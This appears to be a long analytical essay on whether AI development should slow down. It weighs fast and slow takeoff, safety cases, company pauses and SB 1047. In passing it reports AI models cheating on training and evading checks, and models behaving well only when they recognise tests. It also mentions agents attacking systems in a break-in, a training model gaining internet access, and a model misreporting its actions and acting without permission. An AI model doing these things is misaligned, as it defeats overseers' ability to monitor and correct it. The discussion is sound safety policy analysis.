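The evidence for the possible disasters of haste and delay differs in quality. Nobody doubts that 170,000 people die each day, but the claim that superintelligence would soon save most of them is as speculative as the claim that it would escape control. Both claims assume an AI far more capable than any scientist. A critic who dismisses a rapid takeoff because they consider such an AI science fiction cannot also count on it to cure ageing, and someone who fears its power should admit that it might do great good.

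The two risks also differ in whether people can change course. The deaths during a delay are permanent, but the survivors can end the delay when they learn more, which is the source of the option value discussed earlier. They could not reverse a rapid takeoff by a badly aimed AI. This difference disappears if a pause is likely to become permanent, as Bostrom fears it might, so an expiry date makes a pause easier to defend.

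People also have substitutes for many of the benefits of superintelligence. Doctors can look for treatments for ageing and cancer with ordinary research and specialised AI that does not redesign itself, and governments can prepare for pandemics without superintelligence. These substitutes may be slower, but they reduce the harm from a delay. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they would have no comparable substitute for that control.

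Without these differences, the two sides would balance. Suppose astronomers found an object that would destroy the Earth in five years, and engineers had good reason to think that only a superintelligence could deflect it in time. Delay would then threaten a loss as credible and permanent as one from a rapid takeoff. The precautionary argument would give people as much reason to hurry as to wait, and they would have to choose by estimating which disaster was more likely, however rough their estimates.

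## Whether caution is still warranted if takeoff is slow

In most of the examples so far, caution is valuable in the case where AI improves too fast for people to correct it. Hanson thinks that without that case, little of the argument remains. In 2017 he wrote that a foom was the main reason for society, as opposed to the teams building AI, to worry now about keeping AI under control. He acknowledged one other motive, a wish for the present generation to control every later one, but he thought this very hard to achieve and not obviously worth attempting.

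He agreed that law, competition and politics might fail to restrain an AI that became more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months, and that people's safety would then depend on how well its builders had designed it beforehand. But he considered this improbable and preferred to wait.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson accepts that AI will eventually deserve a good deal of effort, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he objected to the timing. He argued that people will know more later and can spend then whatever they save now. He imagined someone in the year 1000 asking scholars to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and said that building up a field of research so far in advance "is crazy". He thought that people who anticipate problems usefully are nearly always working from a concrete design.

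In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson argued that people who invest their money now can pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $4.3 million in 30 years and $130 million in a century, but to only $1.16 million in three years. The argument is therefore strong if dangerous AI is a century away, which was Hanson's minimum estimate in 2019, but weak if it is three years away.

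Hanson recognised that the chance of AI arriving early matters as well as the average date. That chance depends on what he calls "lumpiness", the share of progress that comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI would arrive in a single jump that could happen at any time, the chance is 0.5% in any year and about 5% over the next decade. Hanson agreed that people would then have to start work early. If AI instead requires thousands of small steps, so that it arrives within 10% or so of the expected date, the chance over the next decade is practically zero. Hanson thought the evidence favoured small steps. For instance, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of its citations.

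Hanson also expected people to notice problems in time. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon replace it. An AI running a company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. He compared this to a coup, which societies already have ways of handling, and saw no reason to fear a coup by an AI more than one by people. Where a failure might hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he thought liability insurance would be enough.

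Insurance is the weakest part of this case, because it works only if somebody can pay for the damage and somebody survives to make a claim. Suppose a company's AI has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. If the company and its insurer could pay at most $100 billion between them, their own expected loss is only $1 billion, so they have a financial reason to spend about a hundredth of what the danger would justify on prevention.

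Hanson also worried that acting early would teach the public to treat concern about AI as fearmongering and to ignore it when the problem became acute. This is a good reason to word warnings carefully but a poor reason to delay research, which people can do without alarming anyone.

### How the case for waiting has aged

Hanson's assumptions about timing look weaker than they did in 2019. He said then that he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI claimed that researchers were almost there. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) comes close to claiming this. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings that made ChatGPT possible, and he now expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it starts to automate AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than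 the best people at almost everything.

Christiano may be wrong, and his forecast does not refute Hanson's evidence about small steps. But the comparison with the year 1000 no longer fits, because researchers now have working systems whose failures they can study, which was Hanson's own condition for useful safety work.

Hanson's view seems to have changed very little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement, in which he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards, the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He has put the probability of the foom scenario at much less than 1%, and in a later debate he thought people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. By the autumn of 2026, he was blogging mainly about morality and the drift of human culture. The title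 of one September post, "Don't Other AIs", fits his long-standing reluctance to treat AI as an enemy.

Hanson's forecast is hardly reassuring, though. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, growth that would take sixty years at the present rate. Someone who accepted all of his views would still want people to prepare carefully for that decade, and would disagree with Christiano mostly about when to begin.

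### An AI that stops improving early

In a discussion of Hanson's essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), a reader objected that many people who fear AI have a slow takeoff in mind. An AI might, for example, stop improving well short of a full foom but already be powerful enough to dominate people. In the post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, Mass Driver imagines a supercomputer that starts at 10²⁰ operations a second and hits a hard limit at 10²⁵. That would be far too little for the most ambitious things people have hoped for from a superintelligence, which he supposed would take 10³⁶, but it might still be enough to seize cars, satellites and factories, or to manipulate political leaders.

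Mass Driver said his numbers were surely wrong by many orders of magnitude, but they still illustrate a sound point. The limits of hardware and software are unrelated to what people can defend themselves against, so proof that self-improvement must stop somewhere would not show that it stops at a safe level.

Rival AIs are a better reason for doubt. If one AI gets stuck at a limit, others can catch up, and Hanson argues that they would restrain one another as armies do. Mass Driver answers that an AI that controls more of the internet and more factories will grow faster than its competitors, so the first to get ahead will stay ahead. This is true only if growth has increasing returns. Suppose two AIs gather resources according to the growth equation used earlier, and one starts with 10% more than the other. After 1.8 years, it has three and a half times as much if k = 1.5, but only about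 5% more if k = 0.5. An AI that can no longer improve itself would need some other source of accelerating growth, and Mass Driver did not show that captured computers and factories would provide it.

A single stalled AI could therefore dominate early, but only under a special assumption. A balance of power among many AIs might not protect people, since armies that deter each other can still mistreat civilians.

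### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a danger that does not require a rapid takeoff or an attack by AI. People influence companies, governments and culture partly because these depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to defend influence in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to change the law.

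In a slow takeoff, workers can lose their bargaining power through steps that are each voluntary and profitable. If people do nine tenths of the work at a power company, a strike cuts off the electricity and the managers have to negotiate, but the managers can wait out a strike if people do only a fiftieth of it. Nobody need have intended this change, and it may not have happened on any particular day.

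Hanson replies that AI will mostly help or harm people through the roles it takes over from humans, such as employer or landlord, where competition already limits harm. Tenants can move out, and they will have AI advisers of their own. He adds that firms and governments have for centuries been far more intelligent than any individual, and that people do not seem much worse off for it.

Competition may not protect people who are no longer economically useful. Landlords compete for tenants because tenants pay rent, and competition among transport firms did not help horses once engines were cheaper. Past firms and governments consisted of people and could not act without them, so their record is weak evidence about organisations that could act without people. Competition might even speed up the shift to such organisations, because a company that kept slower human managers would lose business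 to one that replaced them.

Ownership is a stronger defence than competition. People who owned shares in AI companies would have an income even if nobody wanted their labour. Hanson points out that older generations usually save enough for a comfortable retirement as they lose control of the world to younger ones. But the old also rely on courts and police to protect their savings, and on younger people who expect to grow old themselves. If AI ran the courts and the police, the owners would be safe only as long as it respected their claims.

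This dispute is partly about values. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania presents Hanson as doubting a foom but expecting artificial life to rule the Earth eventually. A person who regards such successors as descendants may accept that outcome, while someone who wants people to remain in charge will consider it a catastrophe. For the second person, premise 3 can be true without a rapid takeoff, because control that people give up gradually could be as hard to recover as control they lose in a week.

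### Dangerous technology in many hands

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in a 2025 essay that even an obedient AI could be dangerous. A deep understanding of nature has given people both medicines and weapons, and he fears that AI will help science uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways of causing mass destruction. Teaching AI to do what its users want would not help if a few users wanted to cause such destruction.

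The danger depends on how many people have access to such a recipe, regardless of how fast takeoff is. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If a thousand people could follow it, the chance that at least one would is about 0.1%. If ten million could, the chance is over 99.99%.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI might act on its own motives, but agrees that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Written by long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, it says that new risks usually look much like old ones, and that the plausible remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping than either side in the AI debate admits.

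One serious objection to Nielsen is that a recipe is seldom the only thing a would-be attacker lacks. They may also need materials, equipment and practice, all of which give the authorities a chance to intervene. AI also helps defenders, who are more numerous and have more money, and in a slow takeoff they would have time to answer each new threat before the next one appeared. This objection is persuasive for hacking, where engineers can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but less so for an engineered disease, because a vaccine has to be manufactured and people persuaded to take it while the disease spreads. Restricting who can use the most dangerous AI abilities would therefore be worthwhile even if progress were gradual.

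### Warning shots

Hanson's case for waiting depends heavily on warning shots, because people who wait must learn in time that they should stop. A slow takeoff makes warning shots more likely, since AI would spend longer able to cause serious harm but not irreversible harm. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira interviews the economist Noah Smith, who raised his estimate of the danger tenfold but thinks that incidents of rogue AI lower it. That is reasonable if people respond to the incidents.

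In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no event in AI research would work as a fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of groups. If the three had acted independently, somebody would have reported it about 98% of the time. Each student saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that there was no emergency.

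The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 partly supports Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks that the agents followed almost the same path that an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that they did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Both see a reason for concern, which is more agreement than Yudkowsky predicted, but Christiano says that AI companies should probably slow down now, while Breakthrough Journal favours more modest measures.

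A worse problem is that people may make a warning sign disappear without fixing its cause. Christiano reports that current training produces AI models that sometimes cheat to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a company's checks catch 100 cases of cheating in one month and 10 in the next, after it has retrained the model. If the checks catch half of all cases in both months, cheating has fallen from 200 cases to 20. But if the model still cheats 200 times and has learned to evade the checks so well that they catch only 5% of cases, the company will see the same figures.

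Hanson's taxi firm would learn of failures whatever its AI reported, because stranded passengers complain. His argument is sound for failures that people can observe independently of the AI, but much less so for failures they can find only by testing a system that may recognise the test. A slow takeoff helps with these failures only if people use the extra time to develop independent checks.

### Preparation and correction

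People also disagree about how much time they would have. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. As one example, they write that AI went within a year from never having won a match of Go against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

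Hanson also used Go in 2019, to support the opposite conclusion. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the champions, was a jump, but he thought it was no bigger than other jumps in the previous seventy years of computing. Go is evidence that AI need not pause at the human level, but it is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because getting better at Go does not make a program better at designing programs. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, traces the story in roughly the book's first two thirds to writing from 2005 to 2008, which predates the systems that people now argue about.

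Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would be fast. His 2018 essay describes one in which the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first completes a doubling in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 5% for Hanson's fifteen-year doubling. On this account, AI transforms the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence, so governments would have evidence of AI's power and some time to act on it, though they would have to act much faster than they usually do.

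Suppose governments need two months to notice a dangerous development, six to agree on a response and four to carry it out. They would finish four years before the end of a five-year takeoff, but only at the end of a one-year takeoff. If they had agreed beforehand what would trigger a pause, and had rehearsed it, the whole response might take three months. That would be fast enough for the one-year takeoff but not for one lasting a few weeks, when only precautions already in place would help.

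Preparation is therefore more useful if takeoff is fast, while monitoring and correction are more useful if it is slow. To illustrate how to divide effort between them with invented figures, suppose that a programme of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is slow, and that a monitoring programme of the same size lowers it by 1 point if takeoff is fast and 6 if it is slow. If s is the probability that takeoff is fast, preparation removes 2 + 8s points of risk on average and monitoring removes 6 − 5s, so preparation is better if s is above about 31%. At Christiano's earlier estimate of one in three, the two would be almost equally good. Since the first efforts of each kind probably achieve the most, a government that was unsure would do some of both.

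Christiano's more recent views also count against Hanson's claim that a foom is the main reason for society to worry. Christiano was the leading defender of gradual takeoff, yet he now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He wants to slow down until companies and governments have the security and rules they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. His estimate is only a personal judgement, but it shows that someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still consider the danger extreme.

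### Policies for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy, and base their own recommendations on a much calmer forecast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they treat AI as a transformative but normal technology, like electricity, and not as a coming superintelligence. In their 2025 essay of the same name, they argued that AI will take decades to change the economy because organisations adopt new methods slowly, however quickly the methods improve. They recommended resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

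Much of this would be useful whoever is right about takeoff. A hospital with working backups copes better with an attack, whether it comes from a criminal or a runaway AI agent. Reports of failures help researchers judge whether AI is behaving normally, and would be among the first signs that it was not. These measures are also cheap compared with a ban, so they pass the C/L test at a much lower level of danger.

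Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some policies that help in one future do harm in another. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to the mistakes of a few companies. Releasing the models openly lets many more people find and fix weaknesses, but if one of them could start a rapid takeoff, nobody could recall it. A government can't choose between these policies without relying on a forecast, but it can take into account that withholding a model is reversible and releasing it is not.

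Resilience depends on survivors who can rebuild. It works well against the hacking of hospitals and partly against an engineered disease, but it offers very little protection against a superintelligence that has already escaped control. The table sorts the main precautions by the kind of takeoff in which they would help.

| Precaution | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Useful in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
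| Research on controlling AI before building it | Vital, since there is no time later | Useful, though later research is better informed | Yes |
| Security against theft and escape | Must already be in place | Can improve after each failure | Yes |
| Triggers for a pause, agreed and rehearsed in advance | Useful unless takeoff lasts only weeks | Saves months of negotiation | Yes |
| Independent monitoring and failure reports | May give early signs, but little time to act | The main means of correction | Yes, but mostly in a slow one |
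| Backups and other forms of resilience | Little help once control is gone | Limits damage and speeds recovery | Mostly in a slow one |
| Liability insurance | Nobody may remain to pay or claim | Covers ordinary accidents | No |
| Protecting people's income and political influence | Too slow to matter | The main defence against gradual disempowerment | No |
| Open release of powerful models | Could spread a system that nobody can recall | Helps defenders, and attackers too | No |

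## What treating AI as dangerous requires in practice

Some precautions would require giving up far more than others, so nobody can sensibly accept or reject them all together. A person can support safety research and oppose a ban without contradiction, because each needs its own evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to imagining AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, people should ask of each measure how much it would lower the danger and what they would give up for it.

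### From safety research to a ban

| Measure | Main cost | It works only if | Must other developers comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Staff and computing power | Results arrive in time and developers use them | No, and they can share the results |
| Testing and reporting | Small for a large developer | Tests find abilities that a model may hide | Not for one developer's own systems |
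| Secure development | Computing power and slower research | Barriers hold against the model inside them | No, but a rival's system stays as dangerous |
| Release conditions | Lost sales | The danger comes from outside users | Partly, since a rival may release a similar model |
| Temporary pause | Delayed benefits and a smaller lead | People use the time to reduce the danger | Yes, if rivals are close behind |
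| Ban on superintelligence | Its benefits, for as long as the ban lasts | Authorities can detect and stop forbidden projects | Yes, almost everywhere |

Safety research is the easiest precaution to justify, but it takes staff away from building other things. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and related work, and is moving over a hundred more.

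Testing also takes fairly few resources, but it can miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures when its employees used the model. It suspended their access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

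Secure development takes more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would get about 83% as much work done as it would without monitoring. That reduction is a substantial burden for a business, though small compared with abandoning the work.

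Release conditions are the least relevant to a rapid takeoff. They protect the public from what customers might do with a model, but a policy against a rapid takeoff has to cover training and internal use.

The value of each measure depends on which others are already in place. Suppose the danger is 4%, secure development would halve it, and a pause would halve whatever remained. The pause would remove two percentage points on its own, but only one if secure development was already in place. Each measure should therefore pass the C/L test for the danger that remains after cheaper measures are adopted.

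### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The rule "stop if danger is shown" lets a developer continue until somebody produces evidence of danger, while "proceed if safety is shown" requires the developer to wait for evidence of safety. Both rules lead to the same decision when tests are clear.

To compare them, imagine 1,000 new AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous, and tests with these results:

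| Test result | Safe systems | Dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Appears safe | 570 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 361 | 25 |
| Appears dangerous | 19 | 20 |

If developers stop only when danger is shown, they go ahead with 30 dangerous systems and hold back 19 safe ones. Proceeding only when safety is shown reduces the dangerous systems to 5 but holds back 380 safe ones. This stricter rule stops 25 more dangerous systems and holds back 361 more safe ones, or about 14 for each dangerous one. It is the better rule if going ahead with a dangerous system does more than about 14 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

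The stricter rule may not be worthwhile for a customer-service chatbot, whose mistakes a company can correct, but it easily is for a system that could permanently escape human control. The ratio also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were dangerous and the tests were just as accurate, the stricter rule would hold back about 150 safe systems for each additional dangerous one it stopped. Choosing a burden of proof therefore still requires a rough estimate of the danger. Better tests make the choice less important because they leave fewer inconclusive cases.

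Company policies originally leaned towards the more permissive rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three policies under which developers would halt development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient for the risks. How cautious such a policy is depends heavily on what the company does when it cannot tell how capable a model is.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. The company tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One of its criteria for tracking an ability is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.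 The precautionary argument focuses on a rapid takeoff for the same reason.

OpenAI has applied the High threshold without waiting for proof. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI later said that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity, a policy that closely resembles the rule of treating every gun as loaded. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in that area.

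OpenAI went further in August 2026 with a model called Astra. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Twenty-five days later, the company concluded that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, its staff would have kept using the model under weaker controls.

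OpenAI continued developing Astra under an intermediate rule, which lets a developer proceed with a system whose safety is uncertain if it strengthens its precautions, rather than requiring it to stop or prove the system safe. The main question under this rule is whether the precautions are enough, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, which simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier model tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

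These are large improvements, but neither figure is a probability of harm. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, such as restricting suspicious accounts. Even if a model made no attacks in 100 tests, its true attack rate could be as high as 3%. The rate could be higher in real use if the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

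### What a safety case contains

When developers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to provide evidence of safety, they write a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the requirement to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A developer therefore doesn't have to prove that nothing could go wrong, but someone has to decide which risks are acceptable.

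A safety case has a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will do no serious harm outside the laboratory. The developer could support it by claiming that the model is not inclined to break out, that barriers would hold if it tried, and that monitors would catch it in time if the barriers failed. The evidence might be tests of the model's behaviour, results of staged attacks on the barriers, and records of how quickly staff respond to alarms.

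Suppose each of these three protections has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is also a 2% chance of a single flaw that defeats all of them, such as the model being able to fool both its testers and its monitors, the chance of total failure is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. A good safety case has to justify assuming independence, which may be the hardest part when every test is of the same AI.

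On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team explains how it will align, contain and monitor the model. Someone outside the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

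The evidence has to remain valid after training begins. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of this awareness that block further work. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment.

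A dissent report is a sensible check on a team that wants its own project to succeed, and individual vetoes prevent cautious reviewers from being outvoted. But every reviewer works for a company that gains from going ahead. Auditors would also have the access needed to check the argument, and their independence would matter more than the number of vetoes.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It was nevertheless using safety cases by November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and concedes that the new requirements slow releases down.

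Safety cases have a more basic limit when an AI can improve itself, because evidence about today's model is only weak evidence about a successor that the model designs. The developer would need a new safety case for each successor and enough time to write it. A rapid takeoff would not allow that time unless the developer chose to slow down or a law required it.

### Waiting between generations

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI on fully autonomous self-improvement: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law under which a company that trained a much more capable frontier model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which its researchers may use a new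 model for safety and security work once they have checked that it is safe to use internally.

A fixed wait between redesigns limits the speed of a foom. In the earlier example of an AI whose redesigns each take half as long as the last, ten rounds took just under two years, and all the later rounds together would take less than a day. With a 75-day wait between rounds, ten rounds take nearly four years, and every later round takes at least 75 days. If each round doubles capability, the AI can then improve at most about 29-fold a year. That is still extremely fast, but its developers would have more than two months to study each version before it helped to build the next. With a 14-day wait, they would have only two weeks, and the maximum rate of improvement would be far higher.

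The rule works only if improvement comes in separate generations that a regulator can count. An AI that rewrote its own tools, or the code that was training it, might improve enormously before anyone declared it a new model. A developer could also label capabilities research as safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Anthropic decides which is which. And the time the rule provides is only as useful as what researchers can learn in it. Even so, the rule directly targets the feedback that could cause a rapid takeoff, and it sacrifices much less than stopping AI development would.

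### Pauses and promises under competition

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no pause followed. In 2026, companies paused some work, but most of these pauses lasted only weeks.

| Work paused in 2026 | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra |
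| OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | To set stricter safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days in September | An AI in training had gained limited internet access |
| Start of initial training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | To improve security and alignment |

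ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* is the source for the length of the September pause. It also describes a new system that lets OpenAI halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The system is useful only if somebody notices in time that the model should be stopped.

Companies had promised to stop under certain conditions, but competition weakened at least one of these promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reason for this change is that stopping alone can backfire. But the promise now applies least when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to take risks.

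In a September essay, Amodei then called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and he committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a common standards body by early 2027.

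WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's view that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would let authoritarian states build AI first and because AI has great benefits. He considers a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

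Outsiders can do little to check such a sacrifice. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But the company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do little damage, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

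OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company still hoped to train later models from the same base, so the cancellation did not halt development. The blogger thezvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back its strongest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic had not promised to do this, and it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

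A promise that depends on what rivals do can be reasonable, because no company has to fall behind to keep it. But it also gives every company an excuse if none can see what the others are doing. OpenAI complained that it had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A conditional promise therefore needs inspectors, or public commitments with dates that others can check.

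On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. People Matters' article of the same title adds that the limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

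This would place the burden of proof on developers at every step, but the proposal is hard to enforce. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' scores are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the proposed limit. The scores OpenAI published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

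### SB 1047 and the cost to innovation

Legislators can require precautions that companies would not take voluntarily, and California tried to do so in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm. The change to reasonable care moved the bill away from requiring proof of safety, because a developer could meet the new standard by doing what a careful company would do.

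OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt universities and small companies that build on openly released models, because large developers would hesitate to release models that other people might misuse.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving California would not help companies, because the bill applied to any company doing business there. He also said that it asked large laboratories to do only what they had already promised. The spending threshold exempted small developers from complying directly. If compliance cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model but 40% to that of a $5 million one. The threshold is a good answer to the claim that the paperwork would crush start-ups. Li's objection is harder to answer, since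 small companies could still lose access to models they could never have afforded to train, and whether the added safety is worth that loss depends on how dangerous the models are.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so smaller but equally dangerous models might escape it and the public might feel falsely secure. This is a serious criticism of a general AI law, but it is weaker against a law meant to prevent a rapid takeoff, because the companies with the most computing power are the most likely to start one.

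A year later, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's general duty of care, so it costs companies less to comply with and relies more on what they choose to put in their frameworks.

### Laws that invoke precaution

An AI law is precautionary, strictly speaking, when it directs officials to act on incomplete evidence, though people often use the word only to express dislike or approval. The European Union's founding treaties, for example, require its environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions the principle, for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices match that code and California's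 transparency law.

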